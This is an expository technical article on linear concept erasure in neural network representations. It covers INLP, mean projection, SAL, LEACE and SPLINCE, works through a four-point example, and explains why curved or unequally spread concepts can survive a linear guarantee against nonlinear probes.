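# The limits of linear concept erasure when concepts have curved or cyclic representations

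## Representations, probes and the idea of erasing a concept

Concept erasure is a family of techniques that remove one chosen piece of information from the internal state of a neural network while disturbing the rest as little as possible. The information might be the gender of the person in a biography, the part of speech of a word, or the day of the week. Linear concept erasure uses linear algebra to make this edit, and aims to prevent linear predictors, which take a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, from recovering the information. It suits concepts that the network stores along a straight line. Some concepts lie on circles or curves instead, and a nonlinear predictor may still recover them after the edit.

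### What a representation is

A neural network processes an input, such as a word or an image, in a series of steps called layers. The first layer turns the input into a list of numbers, and each later layer turns the previous list into a new one. The list at a given layer is the input's representation there. Most of the subject depends on treating a list of d numbers as a point in d-dimensional space, where similar inputs form clouds of points that have shapes.

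Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on the transformer, an architecture that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it in terms of a running vector for each token, the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the network learned for that token in training. Each layer then adds two updates. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms what is there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write a layer as

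h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention update but before the MLP. So the representation at any layer is the embedding plus everything that the layers up to that point have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Two facts about this design matter for erasure. First, as Elhage and colleagues point out, what one layer writes to the stream stays there until another layer actively deletes it, so a concept written early is still available much later. Second, although every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map, an MLP then applies a nonlinear function to the result (in the original design, one that sets negative numbers to zero), so later layers can compute things that no weighted sum can.

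Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red". To erase a concept, we need to specify it more concretely with a concept label, a variable Z that has a value for every input, such as yes or no, one of seven days, or a number. Here, a representation encodes the concept if some predictor can guess Z better with the representation than without it.

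Saying that a concept can be read from a representation is a weaker claim than saying the network uses it, because a network can carry plenty of leftover information that its later computation never uses. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, complain that the literature often conflates the two claims. Readability is a question about how the representation forms. Only an intervention can show whether the later computation depends on the concept in producing the output.

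### Reading a representation with a probe

The usual way to find out whether a representation encodes a concept is to train a probe, a classifier or regressor that predicts the label from the representation while the network itself stays frozen. A linear probe computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the representation, W holds the learned weights, b is a learned constant, and g turns the scores into probabilities (or does nothing, if the label is a number). For a yes/no concept this amounts to putting a flat boundary through the space and answering "yes" on one side of it.

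Suppose each representation has only two numbers, so that every input is a dot on a sheet of paper. If the red dots form a blob on the left and the blue dots a blob on the right, a straight line separates them, and a linear probe will find it. Now suppose the red dots form a small blob in the middle and the blue dots are spread evenly around it in a ring. Any straight line that keeps all the red dots on one side keeps more than half of the blue dots there too. But a dot's distance from the centre determines its colour, so a probe that can square the two coordinates and add them classifies every dot correctly. This is a nonlinear probe, a classifier that can use products, distances or thresholds of the coordinates. In practice, nonlinear probes are usually small neural networks.

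*Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and looked for the state of the board in its representations. Linear probes did poorly and a two-layer neural network did significantly better, which suggested that the board was encoded nonlinearly. The nonlinear probe's extra power does not seem to explain the gain, because on a network with random weights it had an error rate of about 26% at every layer, almost no better than a linear probe. Nanda and colleagues then labeled the stones "my" and "your" instead of black and white. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes scored 62–75% with the black and white labels, and 99% at the fourth layer with the new ones. Whether a concept appears linear therefore depends on how the researcher labels it, and Lee and colleagues argue that calling a concept linear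 or nonlinear means little without specifying the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset.

Linear probes are still the default, for decent reasons listed in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026). They are easy to train, easy to compare across layers, and hard to mistake for a large network that solves the task by itself. A powerful enough probe can score well by fitting noise. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training the same probe on random labels and seeing how much of its accuracy remains.

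For erasure, though, the worry partly reverses. Someone studying how a network works cares whether the probe found the concept or computed it from scraps. Someone trying to keep an attribute away from a downstream system mostly doesn't, since a system that can reconstruct the attribute from scraps has the attribute. (A probe that merely memorised noise is still no threat, because it fails on new inputs.)

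### Projection, covariance and independence

The mean of a set of representations is their average point. A class mean is the average representation of all inputs that share one value of the concept label, such as all inputs labeled Tuesday.

To project a point onto a subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat slice through the origin) is to move it to the nearest point of that subspace. Deleting a direction w from a representation means projecting onto everything at right angles to w:

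h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

With h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), the product h·w is 4 and ‖w‖² is 2, so the formula subtracts 2 × (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1). The result has no component along w. The same is now true for every input, so position along w no longer distinguishes between inputs. INLP, an early erasure method, repeats this step with a newly trained probe each time, while its successor LEACE calculates a single edit from means and covariances.

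Covariance measures how two quantities vary together. It is the average, over all inputs, of the product of each quantity's difference from its own mean, where a difference is negative if the value is below the mean. Covariance is positive if the quantities tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

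Independence is a much stronger condition than zero covariance. Two quantities are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other by any method. The standard example of dependence with zero covariance is y = x². Let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that y is 1, 0 or 1. The mean of x is 0 and the mean of y is 2/3. The products of their deviations from these means are (−1)(1/3), (0)(−2/3) and (1)(1/3), which sum to zero. So x and y have zero covariance, even though x determines y.

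In this example, x can stand for a representation with a single coordinate, and y for the concept label. The mean of x is 0 in both classes. The straight line that best predicts y from x in squared error is flat, so it predicts 2/3 for every x. An eraser that removes only linear traces of y would leave x unchanged, but a predictor that squares x would still get every case right. The red blob and blue ring are the same example with one more dimension.

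Zero covariance does imply independence when the quantities are jointly normal, meaning they follow a multivariate bell curve. A lot of intuition about linear methods comes from this case, which does not include point clouds with rings in them.

### What erasure is for

*LEACE* (2023) gives two uses for concept erasure. The first is fairness, where an engineer removes an attribute such as gender or race from a representation to prevent a classifier from using it. The second is interpretability, where a researcher removes a concept to see how the model's behaviour changes.

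The reasoning for using erasure in interpretability comes from *Amnesic Probing* (2020). If a network uses a property for some task, then removing the property should make the network worse at that task. Erasure can therefore test whether the network relies on the property, which a probe alone cannot do.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, ran the test on BERT, an early transformer language model. They used LEACE to remove 45 fine-grained part-of-speech labels. A linear probe's accuracy on those labels fell from 89% to 16%, not far above the 13% that comes from always guessing the most common label. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 71%. Some of that drop might have come from general damage to the representations, so they also removed 45 random directions, and accuracy stayed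 at 94%. This is fairly good evidence that BERT relies on part of speech. With INLP, which needed 765 projections to remove the labels, word prediction accuracy fell to 15%, but 765 random projections lowered it to 5%, so this comparison cannot isolate what part of speech contributed.

Incomplete erasure causes a different problem for each use. In the fairness case, the classifier can still use whatever remains of the concept. In the reliance test, the network can use the remainder to maintain its performance, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it never needed the concept. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged performance does not show that information is unused, because the network may hold a second copy or reach the same behaviour by another path. Performance can also hold up because the network uses a nonlinear remnant, which a linear probe run after the edit would miss.

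### Concepts as directions

The expectation that a linear edit is enough to erase a concept rests largely on the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of representations. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that the word vectors language models learn roughly satisfy equations such as "king" − "queen" = "man" − "woman". This suggests that adding a single gender vector to "king" gives a vector near "queen". A 2022 paper by Elhage and others popularised the general idea as the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using that phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

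On this view each concept has a direction φ. The projection of a representation onto φ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to the representation pushes the network's behaviour towards the concept. The strong version says that all concepts work like this, so that a representation is approximately a sum

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

in which the directions are fixed and only the strengths α vary from input to input. The weak version says that some concepts do.

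If the strong version held exactly, linear erasure would work about as well as any erasure could. Suppose the concept affects only α₁, and the other strengths are independent of the concept. Projecting out φ₁ then removes α₁ from the sum, and what remains is independent of the concept, so no predictor, linear or nonlinear, can recover it. Linear methods fail in the y = x² example because zero covariance does not imply independence, but that problem would not arise here. There was also encouraging evidence that language models represent concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues list studies that found linear representations of film-review sentiment, political perspective, refusal, and the latitude and longitude of places across a range of models.

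Some concepts fit the linear representation hypothesis, but its strong version has counterexamples. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the hypothesis into two claims: that every concept lies along a one-dimensional line, and that a representation is a sparse sum of such pieces. They dispute the first, and their best-known evidence is that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. They also note that the circle is still linear in a looser sense, because it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. An edit that removed that whole subspace would remove the circle, along with anything else stored there.

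Linear erasers target only what a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates can recover. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that they therefore guard only against linear adversaries, where an adversary is any predictor trained to recover the erased concept, and that nonlinear probes can still recover it. If a concept was never a single direction, the question is how much of it remains after linear erasure and what can still read it.

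## How linear erasers work

A linear eraser is a function of the form

r(x) = Ax + b

where x is a representation of d numbers, A is a d × d matrix and b is a constant vector. An engineer fits A and b once, on a sample of representations with known concept labels, and can then apply the function to new inputs whose labels nobody knows. The matrix has a null space, which is the set of directions that it sends to zero, and a range, which is the subspace where the edited points land. The null space determines what information the edit destroys. For a given null space, the range determines how far the points move.

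An appendix to *LEACE* contains a dataset of four points that is small enough to put through each method by hand:

- (1, 2) with label Z = +1
- (1, 0) with label Z = −1
- (−1, 0) with label Z = +1
- (−1, −2) with label Z = −1

The first coordinate, x₁, is independent of the label Z. The second, x₂, is x₁ plus Z. So x₂ − x₁ equals Z, and the two coordinates are correlated because x₂ includes x₁.

### Projection debiasing and INLP

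The earliest of these methods deleted directions that people had picked. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and four co-authors wanted to remove gender bias from word vectors, which produced analogies such as "midwife" to "doctor" and "sewing" to "carpentry". They took word pairs such as "he" and "she", subtracted one vector from the other, and calculated the main directions of the differences. They then deleted those directions from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral, and moved each of these words to be equally far from the male and female words.

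This method of removing gender information from word vectors assumes that a flat subspace contains all of it and that a few word pairs are enough to find that subspace. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg showed that the method mostly covered up the bias and that the information was still in the vectors.

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, learns the directions from labelled data instead. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, describe a loop:

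1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept label from the representations.
2. Project every representation onto the classifier's null space, which deletes the direction or directions that the classifier used.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected data, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common class.

The output is a single projection matrix that deletes every direction found along the way. For a yes/no concept, each round costs one dimension.

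The four points show why one round may not be enough. The best linear predictor of Z is x₂ − x₁, so the first round deletes the direction (−1, 1). This moves the points to (1.5, 1.5), (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), with labels +1, −1, +1 and −1. The class means still differ, at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so some linear information about Z remains, and a threshold can classify three of the four points correctly. INLP's second round deletes the direction (1, 1), which puts every point at the origin and destroys the whole representation, including x₁, which carried no information about Z.

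The best direction for predicting a concept is generally not the direction in which the concept shifts the data. Here Z shifts only x₂, but the classifier also uses x₁ because subtracting it cancels the noise in x₂. INLP then deletes this combination of x₁ and x₂ rather than x₂ alone.

INLP worked as intended on real word vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on vectors for words with a male or female bias, and a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the same edited vectors still reached 85.0%. The researchers expected this because INLP is designed to block only linear classifiers.

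### R-LACE, mean projection and SAL

If repeated training is wasteful, an alternative is to look for the best projection directly. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set this up as a game between a linear predictor and a projection:

min over θ, max over A, of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, g⁻¹(θᵀAxₙ))

Here xₙ is the nth representation and yₙ is its label. The predictor has weights θ, the function g⁻¹ turns its score into a prediction, and the loss ℓ measures the error. Training chooses θ to minimize the total loss and the projection A, which can delete k dimensions, to maximize it. The engineer sets k, preferably to the smallest value that leaves nothing the predictor can use to predict the label.

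For linear regression, the game has an exact solution when the data are centred (have mean zero). The optimal projection deletes Xᵀy, the direction of covariance between representation and label, where X is the matrix of representations and y the list of labels. INLP's first round instead deletes the regression direction (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. On the four points, the optimal direction is (0, 1). Deleting it leaves (x₁, 0), which preserves x₁ but gives a linear predictor no information about Z.

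Classification has no such formula. The set of projection matrices is awkward to search because a point halfway between two projections is usually not a projection. The paper's method, R-LACE (the R stands for "relaxed"), so searches a larger set that includes the points in between. It alternates between improving the classifier and changing A to worsen it, moving A back into the larger set after each change. The output is again a projection matrix.

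Mean projection needs no training at all. Haghighatkhah and four co-authors proposed it in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). For a yes/no concept, it calculates the difference between the two class means,

δ = E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0]

where E denotes an average and X is the representation of a randomly chosen input, and deletes the direction δ. The two class means then coincide. The authors compared this with the 35 rounds of INLP on gendered word vectors. One projection gave similar protection against linear classifiers and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. INLP did score better on WEAT, a test for stereotyped word associations. They doubted that it was removing subtler forms of bias, partly because most of the effect appeared after linear classifiers had already stopped working.

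*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduces spectral attribute removal (SAL), which also works with more than two classes. SAL takes as input the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ, which has a row for each coordinate of the representation and a column for each coordinate of the label. A label with k classes has k coordinates, with a 1 for the class that applies and 0 elsewhere. SAL uses singular value decomposition to rank directions in the representation by how strongly they covary with the label, then deletes the top n.

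A post by EleutherAI, a research group that helped to develop LEACE, shows that SAL and mean projection are closely related. Each column of Σ_XZ is the difference between the mean of one class and the mean of everything else, multiplied by a constant. For a yes/no concept there is only one such direction, so SAL and mean projection are the same operation. On the four points, both delete the direction (0, 1).

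### LEACE

INLP, R-LACE, mean projection and SAL all use orthogonal projections, which move each point at right angles to the subspace where it lands. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) drops that restriction. Among all functions Ax + b that remove the covariance with the label, it picks the one that changes the representation least:

minimise E‖AX + b − X‖² subject to Cov(AX + b, Z) = 0

Zero covariance is the right constraint because, by a theorem in the same paper, it is exactly the condition under which no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. And since Cov(AX + b, Z) = AΣ_XZ, the constraint only requires A to send every column of Σ_XZ to zero. That settles the null space and leaves the range open. The solution is

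r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

with these symbols:

- E[X] is the mean representation.
- W is the whitening matrix, (Σ_XX^½)⁺, where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the representation. It transforms the data so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates covary.
- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes the whitening. If Σ_XX is invertible, it is the ordinary inverse.
- P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, which contains the whitened directions that covary with the label.

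So LEACE subtracts the mean, whitens, keeps only the part that covaries with Z, unwhitens that part, and subtracts it from x.

Whitening makes the edit as small as possible. Suppose we rotate the whitened axes so that the first m span the directions that covary with Z and the others don't covary with it. Every original coordinate of x is a weighted sum of these whitened coordinates. To satisfy the constraint, an eraser must drop the first m terms from each sum, but it can leave or change the other weights. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared change to each coordinate of x is the sum of the squared changes to its weights. This is smallest when the eraser drops the first m terms and leaves the rest alone, which is what the formula does. The argument applies to each coordinate of x separately, so the same eraser is optimal even if some coordinates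 matter more than others.

For the four points, the mean is zero, Σ_XZ is the column (0, 1), and the covariance matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The whitening matrix W has rows (3, −1) and (−1, 2), all divided by √5, and its inverse has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), also divided by √5. Take the point (1, 2):

1. Whitening gives (1, 3)/√5.
2. The whitened cross-covariance is (−1, 2)/√5, which has length 1. The point's component along it is (−1 + 6)/5 = 1.
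3. Subtracting that component leaves (1, 3)/√5 − (−1, 2)/√5 = (2, 1)/√5.
4. Unwhitening gives (5, 5)/5 = (1, 1).

The same steps turn any point (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₁).

| Original point | Z | INLP, one round | Mean projection or SAL | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
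| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Linear trace of Z left? | | yes | no | no |

Mean projection and LEACE both move points vertically, because both have to delete the direction (0, 1). Mean projection moves them to the horizontal axis. LEACE moves them to the diagonal x₂ = x₁, which runs through the middle of the data, so it moves them less far. LEACE can be thought of as rebuilding as much of x₂ as x₁ can predict. Its projection is oblique because the points don't move at right angles to the diagonal. If the data is already white, the projection is orthogonal. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that, in this case, LEACE erases a yes/no concept by deleting the difference of class means, which is a common way to remove a behaviour from a language model.

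An oblique projection can make a representation longer, for example by mapping (1, 0) to (1, 1). In early experiments with LEACE at every layer of a language model, the representations in some layers grew until the calculation failed. The fix was to blend the LEACE matrix with the matching orthogonal projection until the total variance was no larger than before erasure. The blend still removes all covariance with Z, because both matrices send the columns of Σ_XZ to zero.

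*LEACE* also compares methods for removing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Only LEACE brought linear gender classifiers down to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close but took around 100 times longer, and INLP did not come close. After LEACE, the accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

When the label is a single number, the formula gets simpler. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, write it as

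r(x) = x − σ · [σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [σᵀΣ⁻¹σ]

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the representation and σ is the vector of its covariances with the label. The fraction is a number that depends on x, so every point moves along the same line, in the direction σ. For the four points, σ is (0, 1), the fraction is x₂ − x₁, and the result is again (x₁, x₁). Zhang and colleagues used the formula to erase how spread out a galaxy looks from a 768-dimensional representation. Before the edit, a linear probe explained 90% of the variance in that property. Afterwards it explained none, while an eraser fitted to shuffled labels made almost no difference. (For labels that are numbers, the guarantee covers predictors that minimise squared error.)

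### How many dimensions an eraser removes

LEACE deletes only the column space of Σ_XZ, so the number of dimensions it removes is the rank of Σ_XZ, which is the number of linearly independent columns. SAL removes the same number of dimensions when n equals that rank.

If the label is a single number or a yes/no value, Σ_XZ has one column, so its rank is at most one. A label with k classes gives k columns, but each input belongs to exactly one class, so the k label coordinates always add up to 1. Because a constant has no covariance with anything, the columns of Σ_XZ add up to zero, and at most k − 1 of them are linearly independent. Erasing the day of the week, which has seven classes, therefore removes at most six dimensions.

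With class labels, Σ_XZ depends only on the class means and frequencies, not on the shape of the data. Two compact blobs and two interlocking spirals with the same class means and frequencies have the same Σ_XZ, so LEACE deletes the same direction from both. If the two classes of a yes/no concept have equal means, as with a blob centered inside a ring, Σ_XZ has rank zero and LEACE changes nothing. Erasing any yes/no concept from a 4,096-dimensional representation leaves at least 4,095 dimensions.

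The erased subspace for a concept with k classes can have rank less than k − 1. If all the class means lie in one plane, the rank is at most two, regardless of the number of classes. The rank also depends on how the researcher codes the label. If days of the week are coded as the numbers 1 to 7, the eraser removes at most one dimension from the representation, but it can remove six if they are coded as seven categories.

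INLP has no such limit on the number of dimensions it removes. *LEACE* describes a test on BERT with 18 part-of-speech labels in which the LEACE method removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still beat the majority baseline afterward.

### Oracle LEACE and SPLINCE

Sometimes a researcher knows the true label of every input, including the ones to edit. Oracle LEACE uses those labels to make a still smaller change:

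x′ = x − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (z − E[Z])

where z is the input's own label and Σ_ZZ is the covariance matrix of the labels. With class labels, this subtracts the input's class mean and adds the overall mean. For a yes/no concept with balanced classes, it moves one class by +δ/2 and the other by −δ/2, so the two clouds slide until their centres coincide. It doesn't flatten any dimension.

Ordinary LEACE makes the same kind of shift as Oracle LEACE, but it uses a linear estimate of the label instead of the true label. In the formula for a single-number label, σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is the best linear estimate of the label (relative to its mean), and σᵀΣ⁻¹σ is the variance of that estimate. On the four points, the linear estimate is exact, so the two methods give the same output.

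Oracle LEACE's edit depends on the true label, so it can add information about the label to the representation, as EleutherAI's post warns. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 or 1, and is 1 for 40% of one class and 60% of the other. Predicting the class from this coordinate gives at most 60% accuracy. Oracle LEACE adds 0.1 to the first class and subtracts 0.1 from the second. Both class means are now 0.5, so a linear predictor gains nothing from the coordinate. But the first class now has the values 0.1 and 1.1 and the second has −0.1 and 0.9, so a lookup table can identify the class every time. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that neural networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE can't add information about the label, because its output depends on x alone.

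SPLINCE spends the freedom in the range differently. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduced it under the name SPLICE. Suppose a company wants to remove gender from the representations of CVs but still predict profession, which is correlated with gender. SPLINCE adds a second constraint to LEACE. With Y for the task label, the two constraints are

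AΣ_XZ = 0 and AΣ_XY = Σ_XY

so the edit removes all covariance with gender and keeps the covariance with profession exactly as it was. Among the matrices that satisfy both, SPLINCE takes the one that changes the representation least. For centred data this is

A = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

where W is the whitening matrix again. The columns of U span the whitened directions that don't covary with Z. The columns of V span the whitened directions that covary with Y, plus any directions that covary with neither label. No direction may belong to both the concept and the task after whitening, or the two constraints would contradict each other.

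Suppose the task label for the four points is x₂. Its covariances with the two coordinates are 1 and 2. LEACE outputs (x₁, x₁), which reduces the second covariance to 1. SPLINCE outputs (x₁, 2x₁), which restores it to 2 but has a mean squared change of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE.

The vectors (x₁, 0), (x₁, x₁) and (x₁, 2x₁) all contain the same information, namely x₁. More generally, Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections have the same null space, a linear model retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions from either projection's outputs, because an invertible linear map connects them. A nonlinear predictor can use the same map. The null space therefore determines which information a projection removes, regardless of its range.

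The range matters for a frozen network, which can't adapt to the edited representations. When part of speech was erased from the input to every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Someone using only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

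### When the concept is correlated with something useful

INLP finds its directions by training a classifier and treating it as a stand-in for the concept. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) object that the classifier will usually use other features too.

The proof assumes that the representation splits cleanly into concept features and task features, and that the concept features alone are enough for perfect accuracy. It uses a maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points of either class. If the task features also help to separate those points, tilting the boundary slightly towards the task features widens the margin. The classifier therefore uses the task features even though it doesn't need them for accuracy. INLP then deletes a direction that mixes concept and task features,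 and later rounds can't undo the damage. In the worst case, the first round deletes a task feature and leaves the concept untouched. Enough rounds will remove all the concept and task features.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained task classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so that the classifiers would not learn to use it. They then froze the classifiers and ran INLP on the representations. A good eraser should have had little effect. In a synthetic task, where the classifier detected number words and the concept was sentence length, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%). On MultiNLI, where the task was to detect contradictions between sentences and the concept was the presence of negation words, accuracy fell to chance whenever task and concept were correlated at all. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In the synthetic task, when the two labels agreed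 in 80% of cases, INLP had already made the classifier more sensitive to sentence length by the time its accuracy began to drop. Amnesic probing with INLP would therefore wrongly indicate that these classifiers relied on the concept.

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on probing classifiers will fail in similar ways. Mean projection, SAL and LEACE use means and covariances, rather than a classifier, to calculate which directions to remove. They remove a limited number of dimensions in one step and leave no linear trace of the concept in the data used to fit them. This addresses the concerns that an eraser may miss the concept or keep removing dimensions until nothing remains.

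LEACE can mix a concept feature into a task feature. Suppose a representation has one task feature t and one concept feature c, each +1 or −1, and they agree in 80% of cases. Their covariance is 0.6, so the covariances of (t, c) with the concept label are (0.6, 1). LEACE has to delete that direction, and its output is (t − 0.6c, 0). Consider a frozen classifier that reads only the first coordinate. When the task label is +1, its input was 1 before erasure. After erasure, its input is 0.4 if the concept is +1 and 1.6 if the concept is −1. Its decisions are still correct here, but its scores now depend on the concept, which they did not before.

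SPLINCE can rescale t − 0.6c but can't separate the two features, because any matrix that deletes (0.6, 1) leaves only that combination. An eraser that left t unchanged wouldn't block linear predictors, since t alone predicts the concept with 80% accuracy. Fitting LEACE on balanced data, where t and c are uncorrelated, would delete c and leave t unchanged, but a linear predictor could still use t to guess the concept wherever the two are correlated. The choice of training data depends on whether the aim is to remove only the features that the concept produces or everything that predicts it.

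## What a linear guarantee promises and what it leaves open

LEACE, SAL and mean projection come with a proof that no linear predictor can recover the erased concept, but the concept can survive wherever one of the proof's assumptions fails.

### Guardedness

One kind of predictor can fail to recover a concept that another kind recovers easily, as with the red blob inside the blue ring, so a definition of successful erasure has to specify the predictors. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, call successful erasure in this sense guardedness. *LEACE* uses a slightly more general version, which depends on a family V of predictors and a class of loss functions (formulas that score how bad a prediction is). V always includes the constant predictors, which give the same answer for every input.

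The best that a constant predictor can do is the trivially attainable loss,

L_τ = min over b of E[ℓ(b, Z)]

where ℓ is the loss and b is the constant answer. Suppose that 70% of a set of biographies describe men, and that ℓ is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer. The best constant predictor always gives "man" a probability of 0.7, and its expected loss is 0.88 bits. A representation X guards the concept Z if, for every loss in the class, no predictor in V has an expected loss below L_τ.

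Ravfogel and colleagues use only log loss and allow a small tolerance. They require the V-information to be less than some ε, where V-information is how much the best predictor in V can lower the loss by using X.

Guardedness becomes a stronger property as V grows. If V contains only constant predictors, every representation guards every concept. If V contains all functions, guardedness under log loss is the same as independence. Linear guardedness lies in between, with predictors of the form Wx + b and all convex losses. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Squared error and log loss are convex.

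### Why equal class means are enough

When Z is a class label, *LEACE* proves that these conditions are equivalent:

- X linearly guards Z.
- Every class mean E[X | Z = i] equals the overall mean E[X].
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every coordinate of Z, so the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ is zero.

The conditions on means and covariances are equivalent because

Cov(X_j, Z_i) = P(Z = i) · (E[X_j | Z = i] − E[X_j])

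where Z_i is 1 for inputs in class i and 0 for the rest. Since every class has a positive probability, the covariance is zero exactly when the class mean matches the overall mean.

The proof that equal class means guarantee linear guardedness uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average point. Let μ be the classes' common mean, and let η(x) = Wx + b be any linear predictor.

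1. Take the inputs in one class, i. They all have the same label, so the loss on each depends only on the prediction. By Jensen's inequality, their average loss is at least the loss at their average prediction.
2. Because η is linear, the average prediction for the class is the prediction at the class mean, Wμ + b.
3. Every class has the mean μ, so Wμ + b is the same for every class. A constant predictor that always answers Wμ + b therefore has an expected loss no higher than that of η.
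4. No constant predictor has an expected loss below L_τ, so η doesn't either.

In symbols,

E[ℓ(η(X), Z)] ≥ Σ_i P(Z = i) · ℓ(Wμ + b, i) ≥ L_τ

A linear predictor can never do better than it would if every input were moved to the mean of its class. If the class means are equal, this would move all the inputs to the same point.

The converse can be proved using log loss alone. Suppose a constant predictor is the best linear predictor under log loss. It then assigns each class i its base rate, P(Z = i). Because this predictor minimizes the expected loss, the derivative of that loss with respect to the weights for class i is zero. The derivative equals P(Z = i) · (E[X] − E[X | Z = i]), so each class mean equals the overall mean. Therefore, if an eraser prevents logistic regression from beating the best constant predictor, no linear predictor can beat the best constant predictor under any other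 convex loss.

### Equal means, different distributions

The theorem constrains only the class means, so the classes can still differ in shape. For example, if a coordinate is normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes, but its standard deviation is 1 in one class and 3 in the other, a predictor that squares the coordinate can classify 74% of inputs correctly.

If every class follows a multivariate normal distribution with the same covariance matrix, equal means make the class distributions identical, so no predictor, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish the classes.

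No comparable guarantee is known for arbitrary data and arbitrary predictors, and one may not exist. *LEACE* conjectures that protecting a concept against every nonlinear predictor without badly damaging the representation is intractable, unless the engineer knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

### Accuracy and ranking

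Accuracy also corresponds to a loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. This loss jumps at the decision threshold, so it isn't convex, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Suppose a representation has one coordinate. In class A it is +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. In class B it is −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 with probability 0.1. The mean of class A is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, and the mean of class B is also 0, so the representation linearly guards the class. But if the two classes are equally common, the rule "answer A if the coordinate is positive" is right 90% of the time, while guessing is right 50% of the time.

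Logistic regression doesn't find this rule. If it multiplies the coordinate by a slope w, its expected log loss (in natural units) is

0.9 · ln(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.1 · ln(1 + e^(9w))

With w = 0 the loss is 0.693. With w = 1 it rises to 1.18, although the classifier is now right 90% of the time, because the few inputs on the wrong side are nine times as far out as the rest and each have a loss of about 9. Even a slope of 0.1 or −0.1 raises the loss to 0.704. The optimum is w = 0, which gives every input a probability of one half. An ordinary logistic probe would therefore find nothing in this representation, even though a simple threshold would classify 90% of inputs correctly.

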